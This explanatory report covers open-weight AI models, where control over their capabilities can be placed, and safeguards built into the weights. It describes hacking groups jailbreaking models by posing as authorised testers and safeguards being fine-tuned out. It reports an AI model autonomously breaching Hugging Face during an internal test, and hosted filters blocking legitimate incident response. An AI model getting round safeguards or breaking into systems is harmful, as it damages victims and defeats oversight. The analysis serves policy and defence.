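# Open-weight AI models and where to place control over AI capabilities

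## What are open weights, and where can control over AI capabilities be placed?

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Only the developer of a closed model and its chosen hosts hold the weights, and users reach the model through a service such as a chat website or a programming interface (API). Both kinds can write software, explain laboratory methods and operate other programs, and both can help a person who means harm. The developer of a closed model can watch for abuse, close an account or withdraw the model, but the developer of an open-weight model can do none of these things for copies on other people's machines.

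Governments and companies that want to limit a dangerous capability therefore have to look for other places to act. A control point is any place where someone can observe, limit or stop the use of an AI capability, from AI chip production to the bank or laboratory that an attacker would target. Which control points could work depends a good deal on what a model physically is and what it takes to run one.

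### A model as a file

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units. Each unit passes signals to units in the next layer, and the strength of each connection is stored as a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how training sets the weights. When the network makes a mistake on an example, an algorithm adjusts the weights to shrink the mistake, and this repeats over billions or trillions of examples. The skills the model gains this way are stored in the weights, so anyone who has the weights and ordinary software to run them has the model.

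The weights of a large model can fit on one portable hard drive. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026, has about 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, the weights use a four-bit format, which works out at roughly 1.4 terabytes. The programmer Simon Willison put the actual download at 1.56 terabytes (Willison (2026), *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

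The first stage of producing a model's weights, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Post-training then makes the raw model useful, with far less computing but much more human labour.

Running a finished model, called inference, takes much less computing power than training it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) estimates that a single copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips. K3 is among the more demanding models, and its launch announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends 64 or more. The model contains 896 sub-networks, or "experts", but activates only 16 of them for each fragment of text, so it uses about 104 billion parameters at a time. This reduces computation but saves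 little memory, because the next fragment may need different experts. K3 is too large for a laptop, but a mid-sized company could easily run it, as could anyone who rents the machines. Inference across all users takes an enormous amount of computing power (Amazon's cloud division once estimated that inference made up 90% of its machine-learning workload), but any single user's share can be small.

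Two cheaper kinds of training start from an existing model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of data. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write better medical notes, but the same procedure can also train a model to stop refusing harmful requests. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights, or a developer willing to do it on its own servers. Distillation trains a "student" model using only the outputs of a stronger "teacher". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot advance the frontier by itself because it needs a better model to copy from, but it lets others copy abilities from a closed model without access to its weights.

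A model alone takes in text or images and produces text. To act, it needs an agent framework, also called a harness or scaffold. This software gives the model a goal, passes its output to tools such as a web browser or a command line, feeds the results back, keeps notes, and repeats until the task ends. It also sets permissions, such as which files the model may touch and when it must ask a person. A model can easily be moved from one framework to another. On Moonshot's in-house coding benchmark, the company's K3 model scored 72.9 in Moonshot's own framework, Kimi Code, and 73.7 in Claude Code, made by its American competitor Anthropic. That is one benchmark, run by the developer, but it gives little reason to think that a model depends on its maker's framework.

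### Open weights, open source and the degrees in between

People often call any downloadable model "open source". The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) used the term for K3 before its weights were released. In software, "open source" means that the source code is available under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. Most model developers publish the weights but withhold the training data and training code. Outsiders can therefore modify the model but, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025), cannot rebuild it from scratch.

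Licences can further restrict how open-weight models are used. K3's licence requires a company that sells access to models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if the combined revenue of the company and its affiliates exceeds $20 million over any twelve months. Willison credits Moonshot with consistently using the term "open weight" in its own materials. For control over dangerous capabilities, the absence of training data matters less than the absence of a technical barrier to using the weights, because a person can misuse a model without reproducing its training.

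Developers have several options between keeping a model secret and making it public. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) later separated downloads available to anyone from "gated" ones, which require approval. Structured access, a term from the researcher Toby Shevlane, is another refinement. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes it as offering capabilities through a controlled interface, so that the developer can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access. Here, the term means the selective version, in which chosen people use or study a model under conditions.

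| Form of release | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing | Everything |
| Hosted access, by app or API | Answers, and sometimes a fine-tuned version on the developer's servers | Monitor, filter, suspend accounts, withdraw the model |
| Structured access | Earlier or deeper access for selected people | All of the above, plus choose who takes part |
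| Approved download | The weights, after vetting | Choose recipients and bind them by contract |
| Open download | The weights | Set licence terms and publish updates that users may ignore |
| Fully open release | Weights, data and code, with few or no restrictions | Publish updates that users may ignore |

The big change in this table comes at approved download, when the developer first gives the file to others. Vetting may keep the number of copies low for a time, but one careless or disloyal recipient can make the file openly downloadable.

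A developer can also move down the table over time by widening access to a model in stages. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how Z.AI, a Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework, released GLM-5.3. Citing the model's potential for misuse, Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings. It then opened wider access and an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

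Moonshot released K3 through its apps and API on 16 July and published the weights eleven days later on Hugging Face, the main download site for AI models. Until then, as Axios reported in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), outside developers could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves. By the time the weights were available, K3 had already drawn attention for how close it came to the best closed models. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 57 on its Intelligence Index, against 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The next open-weight model scored 51. K3's results on individual benchmarks were more uneven. It roughly tied with both rivals on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, but trailed Fable 5 by ten points on Humanity's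 Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, when the models worked without tools. Many of these numbers come from Moonshot, which paired different models with different agent frameworks, so gaps of a point or two mean little. Moonshot conceded that K3 was still behind both rivals overall.

Permission to download a model is different from being able to use it. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release from access, which also depends on resources and on how easy a system is to operate. Millions of people may copy K3, for example, but only a small fraction of them have 64 chips suitable for running it, so most will use it through a hosting service.

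### From the chip to the target

The earliest point of control is the supply of chips, which a handful of companies dominate. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI processors when Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024. TSMC in Taiwan manufactured the large majority of the most advanced chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Any of these firms can refuse a sale, and a government with authority over them can make them refuse. They know how many chips each buyer received, but they can't see what the buyer computes with them.

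Training requires thousands of those chips working together, and most developers rent them, outside China mainly from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The cloud provider knows who is paying, how many chips the job occupies and for how long, so it can recognise a very large run without looking at its contents. Governments can ask for the same information. In October 2023 a US executive order required developers to report any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

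When training ends, the capability exists as a file of weights, and for a while only the developer has it. No one will ever be better placed to examine it. The developer can measure what the model can do, train it to refuse certain requests, and decide how many employees can access the file. It also has to prevent theft, because stolen weights carry the same risks as published ones, without any preparation that a planned release would have included. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025.

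The developer also makes the release decision, unless a law gives a regulator some say in it. After an open release, the operators of download sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can still remove a file. This stops casual seekers but doesn't affect copies that people have already stored or uploaded elsewhere. Site operators can count downloads, but the counts don't show them what happens to the model afterward.

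Hosting gives by far the most visibility into how a model is used. Whoever runs a model for others receives every request and returns every answer, and can filter both, check customers' identities or cut someone off. Moonshot's benchmark results include a small example. Its in-house coding test includes tasks related to cybersecurity and safety, and out of 80 tasks Claude Fable 5 produced one refusal and 13 "fallbacks", which Moonshot lists alongside refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol triggered OpenAI's cyber safeguard on ten. These were test tasks, not real attacks, so the figures also suggest that such filters can get in the way of ordinary users.

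Many companies can host the same open-weight model. On the day Moonshot published K3, Willison found seven providers selling access to it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Each provider could choose to monitor and filter, but a customer who disliked one provider's rules could move to another. A customer with enough hardware can also run the model privately, where no outsider sees the requests.

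The agent framework is the software that turns a model's answers into actions. Its maker can build in limits, and the organisation that installs it can log each command, restrict the tools and require a person's approval for risky steps. The organisation can therefore see what the model does, while the model's host mostly sees conversations. But a user who controls the computer can usually edit or replace the framework.

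The last place to put control is around whatever the misuse would damage. Companies that synthesise DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences and check who is buying. Software maintainers can fix vulnerabilities before an attacker reaches them, and banks can require a second proof of identity at login. Defenders can do this without knowing which model an attacker used, or whether the attacker used one at all, so these measures work equally well against open, closed and stolen models. It is much less clear whether they work well enough, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete evidence about how effective they are against AI-enabled harm.

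### Six tests for a control point

Sastry and colleagues gave four reasons for their argument that chips are easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models. The same reasons work reasonably well as tests of anything a regulator or company might try to control.

- Detectability: can an outsider find out that the thing exists and where it is?
- Excludability: can its holder keep other people from using it?
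- Quantifiability: can someone measure how much of it there is?
- Supply chain concentration: how few suppliers does everyone depend on?

Release decisions call for two more considerations. One is reversibility, meaning whether the person in charge can undo a decision that turns out badly. The other is the burden on legitimate users, who are most of the people any control affects.

Chips do well on the original four criteria. Large clusters are detectable because they fill buildings and draw as much power as tens of thousands of homes. Chips are excludable because the owner can unplug a chip or refuse to rent it out, and only one customer can use it at a time. They are quantifiable because they come in countable units with known speeds. On the same scoring, a trained model rates low on detectability and quantifiability, medium on excludability and high on concentration, because few organisations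 can build a frontier model.

Those ratings cover trained models in general, but publishing the weights changes two of them, excludability and concentration. Excludability can hardly stay at medium once anyone can make a perfect copy at almost no cost. The high rating for concentration holds only until release, because everyone who keeps a copy becomes a potential supplier. Sastry and colleagues call this the copy problem, and note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

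Chips and weights differ even more in reversibility. A government can loosen or tighten an export licence next year, and a cloud company can close an account today, although neither can recover a chip that has already shipped. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. This is a strong argument for caution when the evidence is thin, but not a decisive one, because delay deprives researchers, small firms and public bodies of a model they would have used.

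Chip controls also affect people they aren't aimed at. The same processors are used for weather forecasting and medical research, and closely monitoring what customers compute would expose private and commercial secrets. Sastry and colleagues therefore recommend excluding small-scale and non-AI computing from any such controls.

That exemption is sensible, but it leaves a gap where open weights matter most. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, according to the power figures the authors cite. The 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for K3 would draw about 80 kilowatts if they were H100s, about 300 times less, and could fit in one room of an ordinary data centre. The authors acknowledge that controls on computing power work less well against small deployments, especially when the weights are easy to get.

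## What is gained and what is lost when weights are published?

Because hosts receive every request, they can control how people use a model in at least five ways.

- They monitor use and look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic, for example, scores suspected attackers from 0 to 100 based on their activity across its chat site, coding tool and API.
- They limit how many requests a customer can send, which slows down anyone who is automating attacks or collecting outputs for distillation.
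- They close accounts, as Google does with those it links to attackers.
- They update safeguards. When someone finds a way around a filter, the host can change the filter for every customer at once.
- They can withdraw the model altogether.

Tse and colleagues add that a host can mark its outputs as AI-generated, but a person who runs the weights can remove any marking.

A publisher gives up these powers for good, because a downloaded copy runs without contacting its developer and nobody keeps a list of the copies. If the developer later finds a serious flaw, the old file still works. The copies can also become more dangerous, because once one person has fine-tuned the safeguards out of a model and uploaded the result, people who lack the skill to do this can download it.

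Hosts don't always use their powers successfully, though. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, the policy writer Kristian Stout (2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. So a fair comparison of published weights with hosting should account for the abuse that hosts fail to prevent.

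### Recorded and projected misuse

Some of the most detailed evidence of attackers using open-weight models comes from the security firm CrowdStrike. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises a WIRED article on the firm's findings. Between May and August 2026, four groups used Claude together with open-weight models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. One group used Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to compromise at least 15 Argentine health care organisations. Another relied mainly on Claude Opus 4.8 to break into government targets in Brazil and Colombia.

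All four groups got past the models' safeguards, often by claiming to be running an authorised security test. They almost always used older models. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told WIRED that the attacks involved no new exploits and that the groups used AI's speed to target common weaknesses the victims could have fixed.

These cases show that attackers use open models, but they are weak evidence that publishing the weights made the attacks possible. The groups used Claude more than DeepSeek, and anyone who uses DeepSeek through the company's own API is using a hosted model. Open weights matter to an attack if the attacker runs the model privately, alters it, or turns to it after a host has refused. CrowdStrike found groups switching between models to exploit differences in their guardrails, but Meyers pointed out that such differences exist even among one company's models.

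Other recorded cases have similar gaps. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who used DeepSeek's models against Asian organisations. The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 found that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI, according to Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). However, TeamT5 couldn't always identify the model, and the groups may have had other reasons to attack more often. Criminals' descriptions of their tools are also unreliable. Google found that Xanthorox, a service its sellers advertised as an independent model, ran on jailbroken commercial APIs.

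The public record probably undercounts private use of open weights. CrowdStrike could study its four groups only because they had left their servers open to anyone. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analysed prompt logs that Cisco's Talos unit had collected from attackers' machines, but those machines ran cloud-based tools such as Claude Code and Gemini. A careful attacker with a downloaded model leaves no log with any host, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

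Most of the larger harms people associate with open weights are still projections. Lawfare describes a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with vague, low-skill prompts, and argues that the same person could now achieve as much with Qwen 3.6 running locally. That is plausible but hypothetical. Another projection is CrowdStrike's warning that low-skilled hackers will probably become much more dangerous within a year, which Geller (2026) reported in October in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*. None of the recorded cases above involves a biological weapon.

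The size of the largest open models gives some protection against misuse for now. Running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse to come mainly from well-resourced groups. They leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does.

### Research, privacy and price

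Some safety research can't be done through an ordinary API. Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model produces its answers by examining its weights and internal activity, but an API returns only the answers. Outsiders with the weights can also check a developer's claims and repeat an experiment later on exactly the same model. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*). A closed developer could give selected researchers deeper access, but it would decide who could study its model and on what terms.

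Organisations that hold the weights can also work privately and offline. A hospital can keep patient records on its own machines, and a clinic with an unreliable internet connection can run a small model locally. A global company may see little profit in a language with few speakers, but a local university can fine-tune an open model for it. These benefits are real, but their size is unclear. Tse and colleagues cite research on them but don't measure them, and Z.AI, a co-author of their framework, publishes open-weight models itself.

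Price is easier to measure. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) compares prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers both open and closed models. In summer 2025, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while open models cost $0.23. Nagle and Yue attribute most of the gap to competition between hosts. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, but only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five services sold Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price.

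The study's headline figure, $24.8 billion, is an estimate of what users could have saved in 2025 by switching to open models but didn't. Nagle and Yue calculated it in three steps.

1. For each week from June to August 2025, they took every closed model in use and looked for an open model that was both cheaper and better on a benchmark.
2. Where they found one, they moved all of the closed model's usage to it and multiplied the tokens by the price difference. They repeated this with four benchmarks and three rules for choosing among open models. The savings ranged from 57.4% to 80.0% of OpenRouter's revenue, with a median of 70.6%.
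3. They applied the median to the whole market for hosted models, which they put at $35.1 billion for 2025 by extrapolating from a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures. So $35.1 billion × 0.706 gives about $24.8 billion.

The actual savings from open models were far smaller. Nagle and Yue estimated that total spending would have risen by 1.0% to 3.5%, or $0.35 billion to $1.23 billion, if users of open models had been required to buy the cheapest closed model that was at least as good.

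The larger estimate rests on strong assumptions. OpenRouter handled only about 1% of the market, and its customers may be unusually willing to switch. The calculation ignores reliability, trust and the cost of changing suppliers, which may be why people paid more. It also holds prices fixed, although closed developers would probably have cut theirs if most of their customers were leaving. Users could have saved some of the money by switching to cheaper closed models instead. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out fine-tuned models and the spread of knowledge, which could be worth even more, according to the paper. Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software and has publicly supported open weights.

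Customers have since shifted towards open models. These accounted for about 20% of OpenRouter's tokens in the 2025 data. By July 2026 their share was 69.1%, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) also found companies shifting to cheaper Chinese models before K3 appeared. Cheap models can have a much smaller share of revenue than of tokens, but customers have probably now made at least some of the savings that Nagle and Yue called unrealised.

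### How Hugging Face used GLM-5.2

In July 2026 the download site Hugging Face needed an open model to defend itself after an AI agent broke into part of its systems, stole credentials and moved between several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes its security team's response.

The company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, had flagged the intrusion. The team then had to use a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the intruder had done. They wanted AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials, extract technical traces that would help identify the attack elsewhere, and separate real damage from decoys.

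The team first used commercial APIs to try leading models, which Fortune (2026) identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The analysis involved sending the models large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own hardware. The team reported that it finished in hours work that usually takes days, and that neither the attack data nor the credentials in it left the company's systems.

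The case shows fairly clearly that safeguards on hosted models can block legitimate defensive work at a bad moment. It is weaker evidence of how good GLM-5.2 was. The hours-versus-days comparison is Hugging Face's own estimate, and it compares AI with the usual way of working, so it doesn't show that an unfiltered closed model would have been slower. Hugging Face also has more hardware and AI expertise than most cyberattack victims, and its business depends on people sharing models.

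Alternatively, a closed developer could verify security teams in advance and relax its filters for them. This would have solved the problem of blocked requests, but Hugging Face would still have had to send stolen credentials to another company. Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own infrastructure before an incident.

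The attack also wasn't open-weight misuse. Hugging Face didn't know at first which model was behind it, but five days after the disclosure, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried it out during an internal test (SANS Internet Storm Center, *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*).

### Do open weights deter investment?

Moonshot announced K3 on the same day Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and a public argument about open weights began almost at once. On 17 July Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" in a post that onusoz (2026) reproduced in full. He argued that free models discourage spending on the data centres and training runs needed for the next generation. If free models came to dominate, he thought, the state might have to provide AI as public infrastructure,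 which he called "full AI communism".

Stout replied that a commodity is not communism. Linux, a free operating system, copied much of what Windows did, yet it became the basis of Android and much cloud computing, and companies made money from the products around it. Stout also saw a contradiction in Ball's position. If customers still pay for the best models, free substitutes barely threaten investment, and if they switch, the best models weren't worth the extra price.

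The Linux example does show that private companies can sustain a free product, which counts against the idea that open weights must lead to state provision. Stout's second argument is weaker because it ignores how long a developer needs to recover its costs. A frontier model can be worth its price to customers while it is ahead and still lose money if a free equivalent arrives too soon. If a developer spends $1 billion on a model that earns $200 million a month, it needs five months to break even. If a free equivalent ends those earnings after three months, the developer loses $400 million.

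Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has helped build open models, agrees with Ball that closed laboratories will earn less to reinvest and that investors will value them less highly. But he considers this a net good because AI will spread more widely through the economy, power will be less concentrated in the leading laboratories, and society will have more time to adapt. Ball's claim is an objection only for people who want the frontier to advance as fast as possible. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) records that on 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

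The investment problem may also affect the publishers of open models. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate from Hugging Face data that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its short-term cost to a model's owner. Owners must therefore expect longer-term gains. Moonshot also had a more immediate reason to publish K3's weights, since letting others host the model was a way to reach more users. Demand soon exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity and the company stopped taking new subscriptions, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

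If Moonshot also built K3 by copying a closed model, American laboratories bore part of the cost of developing it. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged on 22 July that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. Ball and Lambert both doubt that distillation explains much of K3's performance. Stout argues that copying through fraudulent accounts is a failure of API security, which the API's owner is best placed to fix.

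Ball's employer sells access to closed models and would benefit from weaker competition from free models. But Ball said he might personally accept the open release of models as risky as K3, which he thought made the world only "a bit more dangerous". Stout doesn't sell models or chips, but he argues in his article for lighter regulation in general.

### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, argues against prohibiting open weights, though it concedes that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. Willison counted 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, Amazon and Hugging Face, with OpenAI joining later. The letter makes two main arguments. The first is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability.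 The second is that if a few closed models provide most of the world's AI, each becomes a single point of failure that outsiders can't properly inspect.

GLM-5.2's role at Hugging Face supports the first argument, but CrowdStrike's cases show its limits. The Argentine health care organisations had left ordinary weaknesses unfixed, and a free model helps such victims only if someone there has the time and skill to use it. The second argument also applies to open models. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products rest on a few open base models, one flaw can cause failures in all of them, and the developer can't install a fix. The letter's comparison with open-source software is also imperfect, because a programmer can often find and correct a bug by reading the source code, but nobody can yet read most of a model's behaviour from its weights.

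Many of the signatories stand to gain from open weights. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models. Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent customers the computers to run them on, and many smaller signatories build products on cheap models. OpenAI's position is less clear. It has published an open model but mostly sells closed ones, and Axios described it as joining Anthropic in warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

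Anthropic didn't sign the letter, and on 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to it in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026). Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Amodei opposed the ban, arguing that the people likely to launch attacks are rarely legitimate American businesses. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and he agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control.

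Amodei disagreed about who benefits from dangerous capabilities. He argued that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Giving everyone the same model would then help attackers more than defenders. He wanted mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, with less capable models exempt. He also called for tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against industrial-scale distillation.

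The letter doesn't mention biology, so the two sides are partly arguing about different risks. Its case for defence is about cybersecurity, where a defender can use the same model as an attacker to find and repair a vulnerability. Such repairs can take hours or days. A vaccine needs trials, factories and people to administer it, and AI shortens only some of that work. Amodei's asymmetry is therefore convincing, but it depends on a model being capable enough to provide serious help, and he gives no evidence that any open model is. He also overstates his opponents' position. He rejects the idea that openness "necessarily" favours safeguards and defenders, while the letter says only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety.

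Testing could settle part of this disagreement by measuring whether a model helps with dangerous work, but it can't predict how quickly hospitals will patch their software or governments will produce vaccines. Someone still has to decide how much risk to accept in return for cheaper models and better research. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, including in China.

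Anthropic would gain commercially from some of what Amodei proposes. It sells closed models, and controls on chips and distillation would slow its Chinese competitors. Axios reports that critics such as the Trump adviser David Sacks see a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies. But Amodei opposes a ban, even though it would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest rivals from the American market.

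By October Moonshot, the leading open-weight developer, had accepted part of the concern. It said it had removed cyber-related data from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping the model's general coding skills (ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026)). It still argued that open models help more organisations secure their software, especially older systems that get little attention, but said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Under this standard, Moonshot could still publish models with hacking abilities that closed models already have.

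## Can safeguards be built into the weights?

Moonshot tried to create a safeguard that would survive publication by removing cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Most safeguards don't survive it. For example, a developer can publish a content filter along with the weights, but users can leave it switched off. Any lasting protection has to be in the weights themselves, which every user can also change. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) accept in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough further training on enough data will undo any such safeguard. A developer can only hope to make that training expensive, and some methods do this far better than others.

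### Why refusals are easy to remove

Developers usually wait until near the end of training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. By then it has learned from trillions of tokens of text, including whatever that text contained about pathogens or software exploits. They fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for declining. This changes how the model answers but does little to its underlying knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes safety fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around capabilities that are still there.

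Anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests. This takes little effort because the training doesn't have to teach any virology or programming. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a few minutes of training on dozens of examples is enough to undo even fine-tuning that developers designed to resist tampering. Casper and colleagues report that people have already published thousands of text models with the safeguards deliberately trained out.

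*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how widespread the weakness is by subjecting 21 open-weight models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, to nine kinds of tampering and searching for the settings that did the most damage. An automated judge scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that complied and were more specific and convincing. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that damaged its safeguards most. A smaller trial found no sign that larger models are more resistant, since the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 0.93 under an attack that brought the 8-billion version to 0.83.

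Without the limit on lost ability, some attacks produced models that complied with everything but had become nearly useless. Qwen3-8B, for example, fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro. Even for attacks that stayed within the limit, success means only that the answers convinced a judge, and they might not work in a laboratory. Hossain and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals, so a hospital that adapts a model to its own records may damage the safeguards without meaning to.

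### Hardening and unlearning after training

Tamper-resistant fine-tuning is meant to make refusals harder to train away. In a method called TAR, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack achieves less. If this worked well, an attacker would need a much longer training run to get the same result.

Safeguards built into the weights have so far worked poorly. When Hossain and colleagues attacked a version of Llama 3 that TAR's inventors had hardened against tampering, its worst score (lower is safer) was 0.12 below that of the ordinary version. But hardening had already cut the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy from about 45% to 18% before the attack. The team then applied seven such methods to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some helped against a weak attacker. Booster,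 for example, reduced one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07 when the attack was short and used little harmful data, but it failed against a full-strength attack. Papers introducing these defences often report that they resist thousands of training steps or more, but independent testers have usually broken them within several hundred.

Unlearning targets the model's knowledge itself. After pre-training, the developer changes the weights so that the model performs badly on a chosen subject and normally on everything else. One widely tested method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal activity towards a random pattern whenever it processes text on the unwanted subject.

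RMU, an unlearning method, looks effective until someone resumes training the model. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and measured how much medical text an attacker needs to restore a model's performance on that subject. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, this took 13 times as much text after their best data filter as after RMU. The RMU model had been much worse at medicine than the filtered one before the attack, but its performance recovered almost as soon as fine-tuning began, which suggests that RMU had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

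### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Developers can filter text on a dangerous subject out of the training data before pre-training, so that an attacker later has to teach the model the subject instead of uncovering what it already learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested a two-step filter by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

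1. A keyword search looked for terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. About 92% of the pre-training documents contained too few of these terms to raise concern, and they stayed in.
2. A small classifier read the rest and separated sensitive documents from ordinary biology.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the keyword search flagged, which was 8.42% of the pre-training documents. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model.

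O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They discarded many of the questions because models could guess the answers. Simply choosing the longest option gave 46% accuracy. On the harder of their two revised tests, where the model had to assess each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models matched an unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

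The team then fine-tuned the models on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted over ten times as much of this training as models with the best post-training safeguards. One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous material. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models biothreat knowledge.

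Filtering has a serious limit because a model can use information that it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and a filtered model answered them well when given the relevant abstract. An agent framework with a search tool could supply such documents automatically. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use the abstracts, so combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it too. That is reassuring about isolated facts, but less so about a long project in which the model would mainly help by explaining and connecting the search results.

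### Does filtering work on larger models?

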